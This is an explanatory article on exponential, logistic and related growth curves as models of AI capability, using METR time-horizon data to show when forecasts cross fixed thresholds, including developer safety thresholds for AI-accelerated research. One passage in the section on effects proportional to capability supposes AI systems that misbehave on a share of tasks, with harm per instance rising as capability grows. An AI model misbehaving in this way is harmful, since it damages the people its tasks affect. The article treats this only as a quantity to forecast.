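# Exponential and logistic models of AI capability growth, and whether a fixed threshold is ever crossed

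## The two growth models and the question of a threshold

Exponential and logistic growth are two mathematical models of a quantity that rises over time. In the exponential model, the quantity grows by the same proportion in every equal interval, without limit. In the logistic model, it grows almost the same way at first, then slows as it nears a fixed ceiling, which it never passes. People who study progress in artificial intelligence fit curves like these to the test results of successive AI systems, usually to find out whether and when AI will reach a particular level of capability.

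The choice of growth model can determine whether a capability score ever crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose a score is 1 today and at first doubles every four months, and a regulator will apply new rules at a score of 2,000. An exponential model predicts that the score will eventually reach that level, while a logistic model with the same early growth and a ceiling of 1,000 predicts that it never will.

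| Months from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 970 |

The two curves differ by less than 1% after one year and by about 6% after two. The exponential crosses the regulator's threshold in the 44th month, while the logistic never reaches it. Either curve would fit two years of slightly noisy data, so the analysts disagree about whether the rules will ever apply only because one assumed a ceiling and the other did not.

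### The equations

Write C(t) for capability at time t and C₀ for its value at the start. Exponential growth obeys

dC/dt = rC

The left side is the speed of growth, so the equation makes speed proportional to the level already reached. The constant r is the growth rate. The solution is

C(t) = C₀ e^(rt)

C doubles when e^(rt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. If the doubling time is four months, r is 0.173 per month and C grows about 19% each month. The doubling time does not depend on the starting level, so C takes as long to go from 1,000 to 2,000 as from 1 to 2.

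Logistic growth adds one factor:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. The factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. When C is 1% of K, the factor is 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. When C is 90% of K, the relative growth rate is a tenth of its original value.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves C on one side and integrate. The result is

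ln(C / (K − C)) = rt + constant

So one thing in logistic growth does keep growing exponentially, at the full rate r and without limit: the ratio of the used part of the ceiling to the unused part. Rearranging for C gives

C(t) = K / (1 + A e^(−rt)), where A = (K − C₀) / C₀

As t increases, the term A e^(−rt) shrinks towards zero and C approaches K from below.

The speed rC(1 − C/K) is greatest at the inflection point, where C is half of K. In the example this comes at about month 40. Monthly gains increase until then and shrink afterwards. The proportional growth rate, r(1 − C/K), falls from the start and is down to half of r by the inflection point. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last, and once C has passed half of K it cannot double again.

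Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which an exponential is a straight line. A logistic curve on the same axis flattens throughout, though very slightly at first. The familiar S appears only on a linear axis, so a logarithmic chart will not show one even if growth is logistic.

The logistic equation comes from the study of human populations. Pierre François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, published it in 1838 after reading Thomas Malthus, whose model assumed that a population grows by a constant proportion. Verhulst took Malthus's growth term, rN, where N is the number of people, and subtracted αN² to account for competition over food and room. The population levels off when the two terms are equal, at N = r/α. He named the curve *logistique* in a paper published in 1845. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, at Johns Hopkins University, rediscovered the equation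 in 1920 and popularised the version that uses K.

The two versions are mathematically the same, but they lead analysts to treat the ceiling differently. In Verhulst's version, the ceiling follows from crowding, a mechanism that researchers can study separately. In the Pearl–Reed version, the ceiling K is a number that an analyst can fit to a data series without knowing what would produce it. Logistic fits to AI test results are normally of this second kind.

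### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the argument about growth curves in AI concerns a single data series from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure used in the series, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

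METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic scorer. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. A task rated at eight hours is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement.

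Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated lengths at 29%. The share is much higher among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems. When METR (2026) released its enlarged suite of 228 tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

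Next, each AI system attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a technical post of March, sets out the curve that it fits to these results. With L for the length of a task in human time, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln L)))

For each AI system, METR estimates β, which measures how steeply success falls as L increases, and h, the time horizon. When L equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For example, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

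The name "time horizon" misleads people in two ways. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works, which is usually several times less than a person would need. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

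METR's success curve is a logistic function that describes how one AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It is unrelated to logistic growth, since it does not include calendar time and its upper limit is 100% success. The growth question is how h changes from one system to the next. METR measures this separately by plotting the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding about the data and not something built into the method.

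### The series so far

Kwa and colleagues estimate that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Later figures range from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For the upper end, Lee (2026) reports the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the AI critic Gary Marcus discusses the Mythos result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

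| AI system | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | METR, January 2026 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | METR, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 min | 117–480 min | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h | METR, March 2026; Lee |
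| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range | Marcus; METR |

The January values predate a March correction, in which METR removed a penalty term that had made all the success curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The choice of tasks creates a larger uncertainty, which METR puts at often a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty is greater for the most capable systems, because a system that solves nearly every task in the suite has too few failures to locate its limit. When METR added Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure is only a lower bound.

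The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the start date used. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the enlarged suite, METR obtained 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. METR's three estimates correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year.

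A quantity close to its ceiling would double more slowly in the recent data, not faster. Some of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes make the trend line steeper. But the original suite also gave a shorter doubling time since 2024 (109 days) than since 2019, so the change of tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

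Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that the chart doesn't show reliability at 95% or 99%. His objection is fair regarding levels, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But the 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, practically the same pace as the 50% horizons. Over the period measured, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would have delayed the date at which AI reached a given task length by roughly 14 to 18 months, without changing the type of curve. Whether the same holds at 99% is unknown.

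Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of results, new evaluations of public AI systems, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an updated plot with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but work that calls for judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which matches the data since 2023 rather than the seven months METR first published.

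### Thresholds and baselines

A threshold, D, is a fixed value whose crossing is the event being forecast. The crossing time is the first time C(t) reaches D, or infinity if it never does. In their 2025 forecast, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold of one month of human work (167 hours) for the time horizon. They extended their exponential trend and got a crossing time between mid-2028 and mid-2031. An exponential has no ceiling, so it always reaches the threshold in finite time, whereas a logistic reaches it only if the threshold is below its ceiling.

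A deviation threshold is crossed when capability, or an effect that grows with it, has moved a certain distance from where it was or from where it would otherwise have been. The threshold is undefined without a stated baseline. A horizon of 16 hours is about 270 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but it may be no deviation at all from a trend. Claude Mythos Preview came roughly three years after GPT-4 and has a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, it would have reached a little under 3 hours in that time, which puts Mythos at nearly six times the baseline or higher. If it had doubled every 130.8 days, it would have reached about 19 hours, and a horizon of at least 16 hours would be no evidence of an upward departure.

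The kind of baseline also changes what the growth models imply. If the baseline is fixed, such as the level on a given date, a deviation threshold is equivalent to an ordinary threshold, and an exponential will eventually cross it. If the baseline itself grows exponentially, a quantity that stays exactly on trend rises forever but never deviates. A logistic falls further and further below that baseline, so it would eventually cross any threshold set on a proportional shortfall.

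## When each curve crosses, and how late

To find a crossing time, set C(t) equal to the threshold and solve for t. For the exponential, that means solving C₀ e^(rt) = D. Divide both sides by C₀, take logarithms and divide by r:

t = (1/r) ln(D / C₀)

The exponential curve crosses every threshold D above C₀ in finite time. Because the crossing time grows with the logarithm of D, multiplying D by ten delays the crossing by only 3.3 doubling times.

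For the logistic, the shortest route uses the ratio C/(K − C), which grows exponentially at rate r. It starts at C₀/(K − C₀) and has to reach D/(K − D). Divide the second by the first, take the logarithm and divide by r:

t = (1/r) ln[ D(K − C₀) / (C₀(K − D)) ]

*Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019), a paper on competing species, derives the same formula by integrating 1/(dC/dt) from the starting level to the final one. As a check, when D is half of K, the formula reduces to (1/r) ln[(K − C₀)/C₀], which is the date of the inflection point in *Verhulst's logistic curve* (2007).

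The crossing time is finite only if K is greater than D, whatever the values of r and C₀. As D rises towards K, K − D shrinks to zero and the crossing time goes to infinity. If D is above K, the formula contains the logarithm of a negative number, so the equation has no solution.

Biologists often define the threshold relative to the carrying capacity. *Analysis of a growth model inspired by Gompertz and Korf laws* (2016) sets it as a percentage of that capacity, which guarantees that the curve crosses it. A higher ceiling then delays the crossing because it raises the threshold too, whereas with a fixed D it brings the crossing forward. In the paper on competing species, the time a population takes to grow from one organism to nearly its carrying capacity increases with the logarithm of K.

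### The delay

Subtracting the exponential's crossing time from the logistic's leaves the delay that the ceiling causes:

delay = (1/r) ln[ (K − C₀) / (K − D) ]

When C₀ is small compared with K, the delay is close to −(1/r) ln(1 − D/K), so in doubling times it depends only on D/K, the threshold as a fraction of the ceiling. The delay is one doubling time for a threshold at half the ceiling, 3.3 at 90%, 6.6 at 99%, and 10 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches the ceiling. For a threshold at 1% of the ceiling, the delay is about 1.5% of one doubling time, which is too small to notice.

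The derivative with respect to K shows how quickly the effect fades:

dt/dK = −(1/r) (D − C₀) / [ (K − C₀)(K − D) ]

The derivative is negative, so raising the ceiling K makes the crossing earlier. The derivative is very large in magnitude when K is just above the threshold D, because K − D is then close to zero, and it shrinks roughly as 1/K² when K is far above D.

The delay formula also works backwards. A delay of n doubling times requires a ceiling of

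K = D + (D − C₀) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Once n is more than two or three, each further doubling time of delay roughly halves the gap between the ceiling and the threshold.

### An illustration: from 12 hours to 167

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The starting value is Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The threshold is the 167-hour working month that Kwa and colleagues used, partly because new employees start to be worth their pay after about a month. The doubling time is four months. Every curve has the same r, and K stays fixed throughout.

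| Ceiling K (hours) | K as a multiple of D | Delay (months) | Crossing time (months) | dt/dK (days per hour of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | – | 0 | 15.2 | – |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 16.2 | −0.03 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 18.1 | −0.30 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 25.2 | −4.4 |
| 170 | 1.02 | 22.9 | 38.1 | −57 |
| 160 | 0.96 | – | never | – |

A ceiling of 1,000 hours delays the crossing by a month compared with no ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 200 hours to 170 delays it by thirteen months, and with a ceiling of 160 hours the curve never crosses the threshold.

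Only a very narrow range of ceilings causes a long delay. The delay exceeds a year only if K is between 167 and 189 hours, two years only if K is below 169.5 hours, and three years only if K is within about 20 minutes of the threshold. A crossing ten years from the start would need a ceiling less than a hundredth of a second above 167 hours, which is an absurdly precise belief about AI. So someone who expects AI to reach a one-month horizon, but not until the late 2030s, needs to assume slower growth than a four-month doubling time or a curve other than the logistic.

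It is hard to tell from a logistic curve's levels on the way up whether its ceiling is above or below the threshold. After 15.2 months, when the exponential reaches the threshold of 167 hours, the logistic with a ceiling of 170 hours is at 87 hours and the one with a ceiling of 160 is at 85. The logistic with the 170-hour ceiling crosses the threshold 23 months later, and the other never does.

A logistic curve can also cross the threshold before its growth visibly slows. With a ceiling of 400 hours, the 167-hour threshold lies below the inflection point, so the horizon's monthly gain is still increasing at the crossing. With a ceiling of 200 hours, the inflection comes in month 16, more than nine months before the crossing.

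### The ceiling compared with the growth rate

In both crossing formulas, r appears only in the factor 1/r, so doubling r halves every crossing time in the table. With a two-month doubling time, the exponential crosses in month 8 and the logistic with a ceiling of 170 crosses in month 19. With an eight-month doubling time, they cross in months 30 and 76. The logistic with a ceiling of 160 never crosses at any growth rate.

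For most ceilings, though, uncertainty about r affects the date more. With METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 197 days, the exponential crosses the threshold after about 11, 16 and 25 months. Those dates span more than a year, whereas lowering the ceiling from infinity to 400 hours delays the crossing by three months. A 1% error in r always changes the crossing time by about 1%. In this example, a 1% error in K has a larger effect only if K is below about 206 hours, 23% above the threshold.

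The starting value is also uncertain. When METR left out its public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the system had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Other reasonable success curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes delays the exponential's crossing by three months, about as much as a ceiling of 400 hours does. Across the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the crossing time ranges from 20 months (starting at 5 hours) to 5 months (starting at 66 hours).

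Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon by resampling tasks, runs and AI systems, changing the statistical settings and adding noise to the task lengths. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Each of these perturbations changes the level or slope of a fitted exponential, so none of them could have produced a ceiling below one month. They note that the analysis leaves out future changes in the trend, and that these, together with doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, account for most of the uncertainty. The two-year interval therefore measures how well the data determine the exponential, not the full uncertainty about when AI will reach a one-month horizon.

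### Which growth rate to match

The table gives every curve the same r. But r in the logistic is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and an analyst observes growth at the levels AI has already reached. If g is the proportional growth rate today, the logistic equation implies g = r(1 − C₀/K), and therefore

r = g / (1 − C₀/K)

A logistic that matches today's growth rate needs a higher r than the exponential does, so it crosses earlier than the table shows. Its crossing time is the one in the table multiplied by (1 − C₀/K). In the illustration, this makes little difference, because 12 hours is a small part of any of the ceilings:

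| Ceiling K (hours) | Same r (months) | Same growth rate today (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| 200 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| 170 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| 160 | never | never |

The choice of convention matters more for a quantity that has already reached a large fraction of its ceiling. If C₀ is half of K, then r is twice g, and matching today's growth rate halves the crossing time. A doubling time estimated from past data, such as METR's, falls between the two conventions because it averages over a period when the curve was further from its ceiling.

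Under both conventions the logistic crosses later than the exponential, and only if K exceeds D.

### Other curves with the same ceiling

The logistic is only one way of approaching a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write a general S-curve as

dC/dt = r H(C) C

where H is a damping function, a brake that falls to zero at the ceiling. For the logistic, H is 1 − C/K. The time needed to go from C₀ to D is the integral of 1/(r H(C) C) between those levels. As long as H is positive everywhere below K, this is finite for every D below K, and no curve of this kind can pass K. The brake changes the date of the crossing but not the condition for it.

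In one of their examples, growth stays exactly exponential until C reaches half the ceiling. In the illustration, a ceiling of 400 hours would then cause no delay, because 167 hours is less than half of 400. They also plot several curves that have the same ceiling and are identical up to the inflection point, but then approach the ceiling at very different speeds. Those curves would cross a threshold close to the ceiling on very different dates.

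The two best-known alternatives to the logistic are the Gompertz and Richards curves. Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary, published his in 1825 as a description of human mortality. In the form that Crossley and Baker (2026) use in *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics*, with a for the rate constant, growth follows

dC/dt = aC ln(K/C)

Setting the solution equal to D gives

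t = (1/a) ln[ ln(K/C₀) / ln(K/D) ]

This is finite under the same condition, K greater than D. A Gompertz curve slows substantially from the start, because each doubling of C lowers its proportional growth rate by the same amount, a ln 2. A logistic, by contrast, hardly slows until C is a sizeable fraction of K.

The Richards curve has an extra parameter, ν, which controls how late the brake comes on:

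dC/dt = rC[1 − (C/K)^ν]

t = (1/(νr)) ln[ ((K/C₀)^ν − 1) / ((K/D)^ν − 1) ]

According to *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024), Richards introduced the curve in 1959 because the logistic is symmetrical, with its inflection point always at half the ceiling. Setting ν to 1 gives the logistic. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), which fits these curves to tumour growth, reports that the curve becomes a Gompertz as ν goes to zero, if the growth rate is suitably rescaled. As ν goes to infinity, it becomes an exponential that stops abruptly at the ceiling.

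Giving all these curves "the same r" would be meaningless, because the Gompertz constant a is not an early growth rate. The proportional growth rate of a Gompertz has no upper limit as C approaches zero. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) reports fits to the same data from one reef with timescales of 712 days for the Gompertz, 400 for the logistic and 259 for the Richards. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) rewrites the Gompertz so that its constant does represent a relative growth rate. For a forecast, the simplest fix is to give every curve today's growth rate. The next table does this, again starting at 12 hours with a current doubling time of four months, and lists crossing times in months.

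| Ceiling K (hours) | Exponential up to the ceiling | Richards, ν = 2 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| 400 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 28.1 |
| 200 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 44.6 |
| 170 | 15.2 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 76.5 |
| 160 | never | never | never | never |

With a ceiling of 200 hours, the crossing comes anywhere from month 15 to month 45, depending only on the curve's shape. As shown earlier, a ceiling many times higher than the threshold has almost no effect on when a logistic curve crosses. In the Gompertz column, however, a curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours still crosses four months late, and one with a ceiling of a million hours crosses two months late. A distant ceiling can therefore be safely ignored only for curves whose growth slows late.

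The curve's shape also affects what ceiling an observed slowdown implies. Suppose the monthly gain in the time horizon peaks when the horizon is 100 hours. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so its ceiling would be 200 hours. A Gompertz curve grows fastest at 1/e of its ceiling, about 37%, so its ceiling would be 272 hours. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) derives the point of fastest growth for a Richards-type curve and gives an example, equivalent to ν = 2.5, in which that point is at 60.6% of the ceiling. The ceiling would then be 165 hours. The logistic and Gompertz curves would later cross 167 hours and the Richards-type curve never would, although all three start to slow at 100 hours.

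Growth can keep slowing and still have no ceiling. *A generalized Gompertz growth model with applications and related birth-death processes* (Asadi, Di Crescenzo and colleagues, 2020) treats growth curves as the result of a proportional growth rate that changes over time. If that rate, added up over the whole future, has an infinite total, the curve rises without limit, and if the total is finite, the curve levels off. A curve starting at C₀ can cross a threshold D only if the total exceeds ln(D/C₀), which is equivalent to 3.8 doublings for a rise from 12 to 167 hours.

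Two example curves start at 12 hours with a four-month doubling time, and both growth rates fall by half in the first year. The first curve's growth rate keeps halving every year, which makes it a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 241 hours. It crosses 167 hours after 36 months. The second curve's growth rate falls to a third of its original value after two years, a quarter after three, and so on. The sum of these rates grows without limit, so the curve has no ceiling, and it crosses 167 hours after 31 months. If the threshold were 300 hours, only the second curve would cross it, after 44 months.

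## What is measured, and what the threshold is set on

The crossing conditions given so far apply to a threshold on capability itself, such as a time horizon of 167 hours. Developers and regulators also care about quantities that depend on capability, including the harm AI causes, one developer's lead over another, and the pace of progress. A ceiling on capability affects each of these differently.

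| What the threshold is set on | Exponential growth | Logistic growth with ceiling K |
|---|---|---|
| A level of capability, D | Always crosses | Crosses only if K is above D |
| An effect proportional to capability, sC | Always crosses | Crosses only if K is above D/s |
| A gap to a growing baseline | Depends on the baseline | Can cross and later fall back |
| An accumulated total | Always crosses | Always crosses |
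| A growth rate above today's | Never crosses | Never crosses |

### Levels of capability

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement and uses two thresholds for the level of capability. The lower one can represent broad competence across a chosen set of economically or scientifically relevant tasks, and the upper one substantially better performance under the same test conditions. In the model's reference run, which leaves out self-improvement, capability crosses the lower threshold in 2050. That date is an assumption, because the paper sets the speed of research to fit expert forecasts.

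Applying a level threshold to real AI systems requires choosing tests. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose skills that they delegate to AI. In their simulations, human capability collapses when AI capability passes about 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. They place real systems on this scale by dividing each system's score by the expert score on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam) and averaging the results. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86, which crosses the threshold by 0.01. Without the medical exam it would get 0.82, and the first system on their list to cross would be GPT-4o, released fourteen months later. In their sensitivity tests, the collapse occurs anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 crossed.

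### Effects proportional to capability

Suppose an effect of AI equals s times capability, and the threshold is an effect of size D. The effect reaches D when capability reaches D/s, so a logistic curve with ceiling K crosses the threshold only if sK is greater than D. A 10% error in s therefore affects whether the curve crosses as much as a 10% error in K does.

Halving s delays the crossing by one doubling time if growth is exponential, but a much smaller reduction can prevent the crossing if growth is logistic. In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 200 hours and a threshold of 167, lowering s by 20% raises the required capability to 209 hours, which the curve never reaches.

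Researchers often know s less well than they know capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety frameworks in which AI developers describe the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. It estimates harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance of success, the harm per success, and an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the system. The factor is 1 for a publicly available service and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, which anyone can then copy and modify. The same system could therefore cross a harm threshold with published weights and stay below it with restricted access.

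The values that Anterola and colleagues use for these factors are illustrative. Even their starting figure, worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An effect proportional to that figure has the same tenfold range. An exponential takes 3.3 doubling times to grow that much, and for a logistic the difference can determine whether the curve ever crosses the threshold.

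The factor s can also change over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that misbehaves on some share of tasks, with each instance doing more harm as systems become more capable. If the share halves every year but the harm per instance triples, expected harm rises by 50% a year. If the harm per instance levels off and the share keeps halving, expected harm eventually falls, and it will not cross any threshold it has not crossed by then.

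### Gaps to a moving baseline

Suppose two developers follow the same logistic curve, with one of them τ months behind. The gap between them is small at first, widens as the leader enters its period of fastest growth, and closes as both approach the ceiling. At its widest, the gap is

K tanh(rτ/4)

*Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* derives this formula for the height of a growing season, which it models as one logistic curve minus a later one. With a doubling time of four months, a developer six months ahead leads by at most 25% of the ceiling, and one twelve months ahead leads by at most 48%. If the threshold is a lead of 30% of the ceiling, the developer six months ahead never crosses it, while the one twelve months ahead stays above it for about 18 months and then falls back below.

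Under exponential growth, the developer twelve months ahead is always eight times as capable as its rival, so it never crosses a threshold of ten times the rival's capability. The absolute difference between them grows without limit and eventually crosses any threshold set on that difference.

Fogelson and colleagues prove a more general result about the gap between developers whose spending on computing power for training grows exponentially and developers whose budgets stay fixed. The second group still benefits from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, but its effective computing power grows more slowly. On any performance measure with an upper bound, the gap eventually closes. If the measure has no upper bound and its growth meets a mild condition, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. A measure that grows exactly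 like this double logarithm leaves a constant gap.

These results describe only what happens as time goes to infinity. A government worried about a temporary lead would need to know how wide the gap gets at its peak and how long it lasts, as in the example of the two developers.

The baseline may also grow much more slowly than the quantity of interest. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) compares the number of humanoid robots with the human population, which serves as the threshold. The paper counts machines rather than measuring capability, but the mathematics of the threshold is the same. In its adoption scenario, the number of robots rises from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, while a United Nations projection has the human population rising from 8.2 to 9.7 billion. The human population grows by less than a fifth while the robot population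 multiplies 100,000 times, so uncertainty about the crossing date comes almost entirely from the robot forecast. The dates vary widely between scenarios, and only a deliberately extreme one produces equal numbers by 2050. In the UN projection, the human population later peaks and declines, so a robot population that levelled off just below that peak could still cross the threshold.

### Accumulated totals

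Some thresholds apply to a running total, such as all the damage done since a given date. If C(t) is the amount added per month, the total after T months of logistic growth is the integral of the curve:

total = (K/r) ln[1 + (C₀/K)(e^(rT) − 1)]

Once C has levelled off, the total keeps rising by about K every month, so it has no upper limit. Setting it equal to a threshold M and solving for T gives

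T = (1/r) ln[1 + (K/C₀)(e^(rM/K) − 1)]

The crossing time is finite for every ceiling K above C₀. As K goes to infinity, it approaches the crossing time for an exponential, (1/r) ln(1 + rM/C₀).

Suppose that some kind of damage from AI starts at $1 million a month and at first doubles every four months. The threshold is $1 billion in total damage.

| Ceiling on monthly damage | Months until the total reaches $1 billion |
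|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 30 |
| $100 million | 35 |
| $20 million | 67 |
| $10 million | 113 |
| $5 million | 209 |

Monthly damage would never cross a $25 million threshold with any of the last three ceilings, but total damage would eventually reach a billion dollars with all of them. Halving a low ceiling nearly doubles the wait for that total, but the wait is finite however low the ceiling is.

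The result depends on the total being permanent. If a fixed fraction δ of the total disappears each month, for example because people repair the damage, the total levels off at K/δ and crosses the threshold only if K/δ is greater than M.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) compares AI's energy demand with physical limits of both kinds. One is the entire power output of a star, which a hypothetical structure called a Dyson sphere would capture. Another is a stock, the world's reserves of deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion. The paper assumes exponential growth, so the time to each limit is roughly a constant divided by the growth rate. At 1% growth a year, demand reaches the output of a star in 3,000 years. At 15%, which the paper gives as the current growth rate of AI infrastructure, the same constant implies about 200 years. If demand levelled off instead, it might never reach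 the output of a star, but it would still use up the deuterium.

### Growth rates and acceleration thresholds

The proportional growth rate is constant on an exponential curve and falls on a logistic one, so neither curve can cross a growth-rate threshold set above today's rate. Crossing it would require capability to grow faster than exponentially, or r to increase.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two forms of faster-than-exponential growth. If dA/dt = A ln A, where A is capability, growth is doubly exponential, and the proportional growth rate, ln A, rises without limit as A grows. If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. In both cases, the proportional growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

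AI developers use growth-rate thresholds for the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of three frameworks:

| Developer and version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, with automation of research a plausible cause |
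| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, because developers used the AI system |

OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's is a twofold one, but the two can amount to the same extra progress. Anthropic explains its threshold as two years of ordinary progress in one year, which is twelve months more than the trend. If the "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, that threshold is fifteen months of progress in three months, which is also twelve months more than the trend.

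Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They divide the points gained between two of a developer's leading systems by the time between the two releases, and compare that rate with a baseline.

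The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If analysts kept refitting it to the latest data, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and progress might never be five times faster than trend, however fast it became. The choice of period can also matter. In METR's time-horizon series, the growth rate since 2024 is 2.2 times the rate since 2019.

In their test case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That gain of 16 points is a rate of 44 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16 points a year from two earlier Claude systems. Mythos would have had to gain 30 points to cross the threshold, but only 12 to double the baseline rate. On these figures, the rate of progress more than doubled, but only over four months, and the scores alone cannot establish whether AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues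 also point out that the test detects only acceleration that happened before the new system was available to help with research.

Points per year is a sensible unit here because the index has risen roughly in a straight line. On a scale where the trend is exponential, points per year would be five times higher after 2.3 doublings, even if the proportional growth rate stayed constant. For such scales, Anterola and colleagues use the logarithm of the score, so that the threshold applies to that rate.

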